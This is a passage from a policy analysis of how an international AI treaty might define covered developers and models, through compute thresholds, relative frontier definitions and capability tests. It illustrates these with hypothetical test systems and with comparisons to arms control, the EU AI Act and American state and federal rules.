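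New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computation for such models, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher, and it exempted universities doing academic research. An amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue tests. The law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

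The revenue test becomes more important as large training runs become common, because it keeps the heaviest duties on big companies. Only a handful of models have been trained with more than 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Before the change, however, New York's act also covered distilled models whose computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. System D's training would have cost about $7 million if its chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed and cost two dollars an hour, so the original act would probably have covered it. The amended definition sets the same limit of 10^26 operations as California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*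 (2026), and D is far below that limit.

### Restructuring, state laboratories and open weights

Suppose C's developer moves its research into a subsidiary that sells nothing. SB 53 provides for this by defining an affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, even through intermediaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that American courts and regulators have long experience of looking through shell companies, and that evasion would be conspicuous in an industry with so few firms. A treaty could copy the wording on affiliates, but it would not have those courts to enforce it. If the subsidiary were in a state that had not joined, the treaty would also have to specify whether the parent company's state was responsible for what the subsidiary did.

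A company can fall outside the revenue test without trying to avoid it. A new company that trains a model the size of C with investors' money has no revenue from the preceding year, so it counts as a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one. A test based on spending would correctly classify it as large.

A state laboratory has no revenue, so a revenue test would not cover it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before signature, would not treat it as a frontier developer either, because the bill defines a "person" with a list of private bodies that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization". That is reasonable for an American state, which has no role in inspecting federal laboratories. In a treaty between rival powers, the same wording would exempt the developers the parties had most reason to fear.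 Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be involved in the major projects and that the most capable states will be the ones trying to cheat. A spending test would cover a government laboratory in principle, but the laboratory's budget may be secret, and the state can set any price for the electricity and chips it supplies. A treaty would do better to cover any public or private body under a party's control and to measure its computing capacity instead of its revenue or spending.

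Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to regulate this way. If C's developer had released it as an open-weight model, people around the world would be running and modifying copies. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. In California, a frontier developer must itself have used the required amount of computation, so a company that fine-tuned C with little computation would seem to fall outside the definition too. C's developer would keep its duties but could not recall the copies. It must report a critical safety incident within fifteen days of discovering it, but it may never discover what happens on someone else's machine. A rule on developers is therefore most effective before an open-weight model is published, while one organisation still controls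 it.

California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large developers may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

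### What happens to whatever the rule leaves uncounted

The Interim Agreement on strategic offensive arms, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 as part of SALT I, is a well-known example of an arms control treaty that limited what could be counted. It restricted launchers, meaning missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines. The United States could have 1,054 silos and up to 710 tubes, and the Soviet Union about 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes. Launchers were a sensible choice because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

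Both sides then kept their launchers within the agreement's limits but multiplied their warheads by putting more on each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three, so its 550 silos held 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles from the mid-1970s, and the largest eventually carried ten.

The counting rule was not the only cause of this. The United States had begun to deploy Minuteman III in 1970, two years before the agreement, and did not want to give up its lead in multiple warheads. Negotiators may leave something uncounted because one side already plans to build more of it. Later treaties counted warheads more directly. START I, signed in 1991, assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile, and New START, signed in 2010, counted those actually on deployed missiles. But New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a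 bomber could carry many more.

Whatever a limit does not count tends to grow, either because someone is avoiding the limit or because the technology was already heading that way. Nvidia avoided a limit with the A800 by reducing the interconnect speed that the rule restricted while keeping the processing power that customers wanted. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reflected a change in the technology that no threshold had forced. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its gains came from reinforcement learning after pre-training and from more computing time for each answer, so its progress came largely from outside the pre-training that compute thresholds were meant to cover. Drafters should therefore ask what a capable developer could increase while staying within the limit, and whether the treaty would give anyone a way to notice.

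### Comparing and combining the objects

| Object | Coverage | Verifiability | Durability | Resistance to gaming | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | All large-scale AI, harmless uses included | Good for new chips, poorer for those already sold | Poor, since thresholds need revision | Makers design chips to fit under the limit | Difficult for states that depend on imports |
| Facilities | Many sites with no AI chips | Good for the largest sites only | Poor, since chips do more per watt each year | Operators split work among small sites | Difficult where sites are military or classified |
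| Training runs | Development of large models, but not D | Poor without access to the site | Poor, since algorithms improve | Developers split or relabel runs | Few runs affected, but inspectors may learn secrets |
| Models | Closest to the harm, but not combinations | Poor for unreleased or copied models | Depends on the test that selects them | Developers modify or combine models | Difficult, since testing exposes valuable files |
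| Developers | Conduct and unreleased models, but not small firms | Fair for companies, poor for state laboratories | Fairly good, since organisations change slowly | Affiliate rules help, if courts apply them | Familiar in domestic law, intrusive for governments |

Because the objects in the table have different weaknesses, regulating several of them could work better than regulating any one alone. Inspectors could use a chip registry to find where large-scale training is possible. Accounting for chip-hours at those sites would limit how much training could go unreported, and a duty on whoever controls the site would cover secrets, staff and unreleased models. For System E, inspectors might notice a large block of unexplained chip-hours even if its developer denied that any new model existed.

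A treaty's coverage also depends on how it combines the objects it regulates. The three American states require a large developer to meet both the compute test and the revenue test. A company that makes only System D is therefore not a frontier developer, however rich it is, and a government laboratory can train C without becoming a large developer. Each added condition narrows the category. A treaty could instead let any of several tests trigger coverage, such as a stock of chips, a large run or a certain level of spending. That would close more gaps but also cover more harmless activity, so it suits light duties such as registration and notice. For a ban or a licence, where mistakes are more serious, it would make sense to require several tests at once.

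Each added object also gives the parties another definition to dispute and another set of inspectors to admit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that researchers still have a limited understanding of how to combine verification methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses without creating new ones. Even a good combination would probably miss System D if a small firm used rented chips to train it on the outputs of an open-weight model. Covering that firm would require monitoring many ordinary computing users, and states may reasonably decide that the risk does not yet justify the intrusion.

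## Defining covered models by training compute

A treaty on training runs, models or developers has to separate the few that could cause large-scale harm from the thousands that could not. Existing laws mostly do this by setting a threshold for training compute, measured in operations, and attaching duties to whatever exceeds it. Agreeing on what counts towards the threshold is harder than writing it down, and a threshold that suits the technology in one year may be badly wrong three years later.

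### Why drafters count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler 2024) defends the method largely on practical grounds. A developer can calculate its training compute cheaply from the model's specifications or from records of chip use. It can also estimate the figure before training starts, because a large run takes so many chips that the company has to budget for them in advance. But as Belfield points out, people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Outsiders can also check compute, since a cloud provider knows how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's model or data.

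Defining covered models by training compute makes sense only if compute is related to danger. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and a model that performs better can do more damage if misused. All of these relationships are imprecise. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and an ability can seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. The risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk but argue that no better measure is available so early.

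### Working out the number

For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the standard approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

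Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, training the same design on 13 per cent more text makes it a covered model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula and a second one based on hardware. The second multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At half of peak speed, the 15-trillion-token model would take about 5 million H100-hours, or some 2,300 chips for three months. An inspector with chip logs could use the second formula to check a figure the developer calculated with the first.

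The Commission accepts any estimate that is accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 9×10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17×10^25. This margin is tolerable inside the EU because one authority reads the estimates and can question the assumptions behind them, but two rival governments without such an authority could argue indefinitely about a run that close to the threshold.

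### The thresholds in existing texts

| Text | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 FLOP | the law presumes "high-impact capabilities", which bring systemic-risk duties |
| Commission guidelines | more than 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate language, or images or video from text | an indication that the model is general-purpose |
| Commission guidelines | a modification using more than a third of the original model's training compute | an indication that the modifier takes on a provider's duties |
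| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | more than 10^26 operations | reports to the federal government |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | more than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | the same reports |

Under Article 51, training compute above the threshold creates a legal presumption, which the developer can rebut, that a model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It can then argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a model harmless. It can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including the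 model's capabilities.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is weaker because it only indicates that a model is general-purpose. The Commission says it could not list everything a general-purpose model must be able to do, so it chose a number that developers could easily check. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A broadly capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP would still be general-purpose.

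The one-third rule gives odd results for very large models. Training System C took 2×10^26 FLOP. Another company could use up to about 6.7×10^25 FLOP to modify it, more than six times the systemic-risk threshold, before the rule indicated that the company had become a provider. If C's developer did not disclose its training compute and the company could not estimate it, the limit would fall to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. The company's duties would therefore depend on how much it knew about C. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, since few modifications are yet large enough to meet it.

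The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), or Executive Order 14110, set provisional thresholds to apply until the US Commerce Department defined its own, which it was to update regularly. The order also covered computing clusters in a single data centre with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its 10^26 figure remains in the state laws of California, New York and Illinois.

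A small difference in wording between the two texts could matter in a treaty. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", whereas Article 51 mentions only floating-point ones. Nearly all training now uses floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler warn that this could change. A developer that trained a model with integer arithmetic could then claim, under the literal wording of Article 51, to have used almost no FLOP.

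Treaty proposals have borrowed the approach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and adds its own, in which crossing a compute threshold triggers audits of the developer's models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if it found the risk unacceptable. Crossing the threshold thus leads to an inquiry, much as in the EU, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above a compute limit outright.

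### How a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Published estimates of this algorithmic progress put it at about 3 times a year or about 6 times a year, with wide uncertainty around both. If a certain level of capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the same level would later take:

| Algorithmic progress | After one year | After two years | After three years |
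|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 3.7×10^24 |
| 6 times a year | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 |

On either estimate, a treaty that set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP to cover that level of capability would not cover it at all within a year. Even if the compute required only halved each year, it would fall to about 1.3×10^25 FLOP after three years. If it fell by a factor of three each year, a developer could match System C after three years with about 7×10^24 FLOP, without copying anything from it.

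A growing number of models cross any fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run in three years would use about 64 times as much compute as the largest today. They also cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, which lets smaller firms train models above the threshold. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2×10^25 FLOP and considers a run of 2×10^29 FLOP, 20,000 times the EU's threshold, possible by 2030.

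Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the compute threshold, because dangerous capabilities become available below it, but the threshold may also need to rise as more models are covered, because duties designed for a few giant companies start to fall on ordinary ones. Belfield says the 10^26 standard should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. Heim and Koessler consider it an open question whether the threshold should go up or down, and add that it should rise if the models above it turn out to be fairly harmless.

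The right correction depends on the threshold's purpose. The EU's threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, and the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is probably far from the most advanced, so the number is now too low for the EU's purpose. The same number could be too high for a treaty meant to prevent large-scale harm, because a model that is unremarkable by 2026 standards can still be more dangerous than any model that existed when the drafters chose the figure.

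The EU's experience so far suggests that a threshold may go unrevised even when regulators have the power to change it. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. France and Germany pressed it to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. By February 2026, the Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Yet in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026)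 reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the coming months. In a treaty, states that wanted a higher threshold and states that wanted a lower one might be able to block each other.

### Staying under the line

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is hard to game because a developer that uses less of it ends up with a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted. This is largely true for a given architecture and training algorithm. A benchmark score is much easier to lower on purpose. But the argument fails if the developer gets capability from something other than training compute.

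Distillation is the clearest case. System D benefits from all the computation that went into C, but its own training took only 5×10^24 FLOP. The Commission's counting rules leave out the computation used to train a parent model for distillation. Including it would also cause problems, because thousands of small models would exceed the threshold if every model trained on text generated by C inherited C's total.

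The Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer later discards, and this could determine whether D is covered. Suppose C has a trillion parameters and D's developer used 2 trillion tokens of its output. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them took 4×10^24 FLOP, which brings D's total to 9×10^24, just under the EU's threshold. If the developer had generated twice as many tokens and kept the better half, the total would be 1.3×10^25 and D would be covered. But the rules exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, so the developer could bring the total back down to 5×10^24 by training on a published collection of C's outputs.

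The EU's rules make it hard for a developer to avoid a compute threshold by splitting a training run. If a developer trains two models with 6×10^24 FLOP each and merges their parameters, the Commission adds the two figures. It also treats everything a developer does to its own model after pre-training begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, so pausing a run and renaming it does not reduce the total. A treaty that limited each run separately would lose this protection, since a developer could stop just short of the limit and start a new run from the resulting model.

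The EU's approach has a gap when one company continues training another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, and an independent company continues the training with 2.9×10^24, slightly less than a third of the original. The total is 1.19×10^25 FLOP, but the first company stayed under the 10^25 limit, and the one-third rule does not indicate that the second is a provider. The Commission could still look at the facts of the case. Under a treaty, the companies might be in different countries, and each country might have truthfully reported a run below the limit.

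A developer can also shift effort from pre-training to post-training. The two main authorities disagree about whether to count post-training compute. The AI Act's recitals include all computation intended to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe only pre-training, and that recounting compute for every fine-tuned version of a popular model would be very burdensome. They also found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14 per cent, excluding one small robotics model.

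That last point is much weaker now than when Heim and Koessler made it in May 2024, four months before OpenAI released o1, which improved greatly through post-training. The omission is serious even on their own figures, because they cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 9×10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 1.8×10^26. For a treaty, the recital's broad count is safer, though harder to audit.

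Training compute does not include the computation used to run a model after training. A developer can train a model below the threshold and then run it for far longer on each answer, or run many copies on one problem. Heavy use of this kind still needs many chips, so a rule on chips or data centres might cover it.

Which models a threshold covers also depends on how training compute is defined. The Commission's guidelines count only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters for the 10^23 test, but for the 10^25 test they say developers should, as a general rule, include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Even the broader count leaves out safety testing, failed experiments with synthetic data, exploratory research and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Most of these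 exclusions are reasonable, but a company could lower its total by classifying a good deal of its work under them. A treaty that specified only "10^25 FLOP" would leave each party to decide what to exclude.

### The five test systems

System A, the benefits calculator, has no training compute, so every threshold excludes it. This includes the version with a reasoning engine, which the functional definition could not clearly classify. System C exceeds both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. A compute threshold handles these two easy cases better than the OECD's wording does, and it also excludes most spam filters and music recommenders.

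Training B took 10^24 FLOP, which is below the general thresholds. B would probably not meet the Commission's 10^23 test either, because it generates proteins rather than language, and its narrow abilities would exclude it anyway. The American order would have covered B if its training data were mainly biological sequences. A lower threshold for one dangerous field is therefore a workable fix, provided the drafters know in advance which fields are dangerous.

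D falls below the threshold unless the treaty counts the compute used to generate its training data, and it may fall below even then. The United States had no special threshold for cyber models, and one would be hard to draft because models learn to find software flaws from the same code and text used to train ordinary assistants.

Whether the treaty covers E, the unreleased model, depends on how it counts compute. A cumulative total that includes training from before the treaty could cover E. If the treaty counted only training that began after entry into force, E's developer would report the post-training alone, which might fall well below the limit. If it counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler prefer, E's total would not have changed since the treaty began. The AI Act has a further gap because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development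 or prototyping before they reach the market.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can concede most of these failures. Heim and Koessler describe the threshold as an initial filter, which picks out models that deserve a closer look and lets regulators ignore the rest. In the defenders' view, it was never meant to measure danger. Other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create, although a platform's risk does not jump at that number. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model, and that the results should determine whether stricter duties follow.

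This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, because a later step can exempt them. It is a much weaker answer for B, D and E, because no later test will examine the models that the filter misses.

A treaty that relied on this defence would therefore need more than a compute threshold. It would also need a presumption that developers can rebut and a body to judge the rebuttals. In the EU, the Commission judges them. Without a comparable body, each government would decide whether its own leading company's model was harmless. The EU's allocation of the burden of proof is worth copying, as is its rule that duties continue while an objection is under review, since otherwise a developer could delay those duties for months by filing a weak objection.

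The treaty would also need a second test, based on something other than training compute, to cover models below the threshold. The most obvious basis is what a model can do.

Finally, the treaty needs a way to change the threshold. An automatic schedule, such as dividing the threshold by three every year, would avoid a new negotiation each time. But the two estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of eight after three years, so a schedule based on the wrong one would soon need correcting too. Letting a technical body set the threshold, as the American order let the Commerce Department do, is more flexible. States might agree to this more readily if the body could change only who has to report.

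If a treaty bans training above a certain size, the threshold alone determines whether a project is prohibited, and a developer that wants to show its model would be safe has to do so before the model exists. Heim and Koessler's rule of proportion would set such a threshold high, so that few harmless projects would reach it, but algorithmic progress makes high thresholds fail soonest.

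## What counts as a frontier model

Any fixed computation threshold goes out of date, so drafters may prefer to compare each model with the best ones of its time. Under this relative definition, a model can lose its place at the frontier without changing. Under an absolute definition, a model is at the frontier if its capabilities reach a certain level, however many better models exist. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition. Some of the definitions it collected compare a model with the most advanced ones, while another covers models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". It also reports that critics call "frontier AI" hype that distracts from the harm AI already does.

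The relative and absolute meanings cover the same models as long as only the best models are dangerous. The absolute meaning covers more models once those well behind the best can also do serious damage.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the AI Act

Three influential texts use the relative meaning, in nearly the same words.

| Text | What it describes | Standard of comparison | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
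| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | general-purpose models, and narrow AI that could cause harm | "today's most advanced models" | none; a political statement by 28 countries and the EU |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | general-purpose models or systems | "the most advanced models" | none; voluntary promises, at first by 16 companies |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(64), 2024 | "high-impact capabilities" | capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models | binding duties on developers |

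In all three texts, a model's capabilities must "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. If one model were the best at everything, only that model would qualify on a strict reading. The plural "models" suggests a larger group, but none of the texts gives its size. If no model is the best at everything, a strict reading might exclude them all. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, led in software engineering. A treaty would therefore have to specify how abilities in different fields count and how far a model may trail the best and still qualify.

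The word "today's" in the Bletchley text could mean November 2023 or the day someone applies the definition. If it means 2023, the definition sets an absolute level, roughly that of GPT-4, which many later models exceed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, reads the same phrase as "a moving relative benchmark". The Seoul text leaves out "today's", which makes it more natural to read the definition as a moving benchmark.

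Because the AI Act uses the word "recorded", a regulator can consult existing records. But an unreleased model may have no public record, so the most advanced recorded model may not be the most advanced model that exists.

### The American order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the US National Security Agency makes the determination after consulting other officials. In form, the test is absolute, because it compares a model's cyber capabilities with a threshold rather than with the best models. A model that was good at hacking and poor at everything else could qualify,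 and any number of models, or none, could be covered at a given time.

The agencies must also "maintain" the process, so they may be able to move the threshold. If they moved it with every new model, the test would become relative in practice, and outsiders would not know. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order leaves the term undefined. In August the White House said that the framework for applying the term was complete but would not publish it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Both the benchmarks and the thresholds are classified. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models are covered among the unknowns. The Center for American Progress article describes covered models with the "match or exceed" wording, but nothing in the order supports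 that.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the public, and possibly developers without a security clearance, cannot know where the threshold is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Both criticisms concern domestic accountability, but the difficulty would be worse between rival states. If one party to a treaty kept the threshold secret, the others could not tell what they had agreed to or show that the threshold had been misapplied.

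Some of this vagueness is tolerable because the order places only light demands on developers, at least on paper. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out reading this as a licensing requirement. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also disclaims any restriction on open models after release. The Center for American Progress considers the scheme voluntary in name only, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them.

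### A definition without thresholds

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) returns to a relative definition. It defines frontier AI as models "at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains", together with agents and robots built on them, and sets no fixed threshold for parameters or training compute. Zeng Yi of Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind the report, whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. The report does not represent any country's position, but it shows experts from China and elsewhere using a common definition.

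A definition that includes specialised domains would cover System B, the biological design model, if it were among the best at designing proteins. Whether a model qualifies also depends on its tools, permissions and operating environment. This is realistic, since a model that can run code on a company's network can do more harm than the same model in a chat window. But such a treaty definition would be hard to verify, because an inspector would have to know how each operator had set up the model.

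### Ten points behind the best

A numerical margin would make the relative meaning more precise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch fixed the index's arbitrary scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. If the best model scores b, a treaty with a 10-point margin would cover any model that scores at least b − 10.

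| Date | Best model | Best score | Lowest covered score | Is GPT-5 (150) covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 140 | yes |
| Before Fable 5's result | GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 | 150 | yes, just |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 151 | no |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 156 | no |

The June scores come from ProPakistani, a news site, and the September score comes from Lee. GPT-5 itself does not change, but it falls outside the treaty in June 2026 because Anthropic's new model scores one point higher than GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, GPT-5 is 6 points below the limit.

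Ten points is a wide margin. METR, another research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of this time horizon. If that relationship holds, a model 10 points behind the best could manage tasks about a quarter as long.

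The scores are also less exact than the rule requires. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. After GPT-6 Astra, the limit is 156, which is inside that interval, so Google could argue that Gemini 3 Pro was not a frontier model and a government could argue that it was.

The choice of index matters too. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, keeps Epoch's two reference points but uses different tests and scores each reasoning setting separately, and its values differ from Epoch's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch's index in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports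 the same top two on a rival index. But a 10-point gap on one index is not equivalent to a 10-point gap on the other. Epoch might also revise its reference points, and if it doubled the distance between them, a 10-point margin would cover half the range it did before. The treaty would have to specify the index, its version and who runs it.

### What the relative definition takes for granted

A treaty against large-scale harm that uses this rule assumes that closeness to the best model is a good guide to danger. The rule would cover at least one model even if every model in the world were safe, because the best model is always within 10 points of itself. If the parties banned frontier models and destroyed every model that scored 156 or more, the best remaining model might score 155. The limit would then fall to 145, and the parties would have to start again. They could instead ban anything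 better than the best model on a given date, but that would be an absolute limit.

Old models also leave the group while keeping all their abilities. Society may have adapted by the time a better model appears, with engineers having repaired many of the software flaws the old one could find. This is more likely if the people defending software get the better model early, as the American order intends for operators of critical infrastructure. But GPT-5 would have stopped being covered by the treaty on the day of Fable 5's result, even if nobody had repaired anything. The case for dropping old models is weaker still in biology, because a better model does not by itself put a vaccine into production.

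One laboratory's release can change another's duties, as Anthropic's did for OpenAI in the example. Under a treaty, a release by a laboratory in a state that never joined could relax the obligations of the states that did. If the parties counted only their own models, their "frontier" might be far behind the real one. They would also have to decide what happens when a model is no longer available. If the rule had compared models only with those open to the public, the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have made GPT-5.5 Pro the best again, with a score of 160, and brought GPT-5 back under the treaty. Using the highest score ever recorded avoids this.

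The best model may also be one that nobody outside its developer has tested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stage of internal deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work before outsiders can, and confirms that the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that would score 178. The true limit is then 168, and no model in the table above reaches it. A treaty that relied on published scores would cover the public models and miss the strongest one, but if it relied on true scores, no developer could work out its own duties without knowing about its rivals' unreleased models.

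### Duties that suit a moving definition

The main reply to these objections is that a relative term in the treaty's text never needs updating. This is a considerable advantage, given how long the European Commission has spent revising its compute threshold. But someone still has to add harder tests to the index once models do well on the old ones, and those tests may not be reliable.

The moving boundary suits information sharing because the parties most need to hear about new models, whose abilities are least understood. They will already have been told about the older models that drop out of the definition. The number of covered models also stays fairly small as the industry grows. If the most capable model turns out to be harmless, its developer will only have filed an unnecessary report.

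The same movement is a defect in a ban. A developer has to know before training starts whether the model will be legal, but under a relative rule, its legality depends on what others release in the meantime. Violations would also loosen the rule. If a state secretly built a model that scored 180 and then revealed it, every other developer could lawfully build one that scored 169. The World Internet Conference report uses a moving definition, but it recommends capability thresholds "set in advance" where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

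It is harder to decide when duties to protect a model's files or report accidents should apply. They could begin when a model comes within 10 points of the best model and continue until a technical body decides they are no longer necessary. GPT-5 would then have stayed covered after June 2026. But the list of covered models would grow every year, and the technical body would need an absolute standard for removing them.

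### Systems C, D and E

System C, the released general-purpose model, is covered only while its score is close enough to the best. The best score rose by 16 points between August 2025 and September 2026. At that rate, a model that was the best on its release would lose coverage after about eight months, though GPT-5 kept it for about ten. A treaty against large-scale harm should cover C for as long as people can use it to cause such harm.

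System D, the distilled model, nearly matches C at cyber tasks, but it may be much worse at everything else. If it scored 15 points below C overall, the treaty would not cover it even if C were the best model in the world. Epoch AI cautions that specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. The World Internet Conference's wording could include D as a model near the frontier in one domain. The American test could also include it if its cyber skills exceed the secret threshold.

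System E, the unreleased model, could meet the Seoul definition, which does not require release. The AI Act's comparison with "recorded" capabilities would be difficult to apply to E before anyone had tested it. The American framework covers models under development, but E's developer would have to come forward. If it did, and E scored 12 points above C, the previous best model, the 10-point rule would bring E into the treaty and remove C on the same day, even though C, unlike E, is already available to the public.

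## Defining covered models by capability

A treaty against large-scale harm is about what models can do, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Training compute and closeness to the best model are indirect signs of these capabilities, and both can miss System D, the distilled model that nearly matches C at cyber tasks. A capability definition is more direct because it covers any model that can do the dangerous thing, however much compute was used to train it and however many better models exist.

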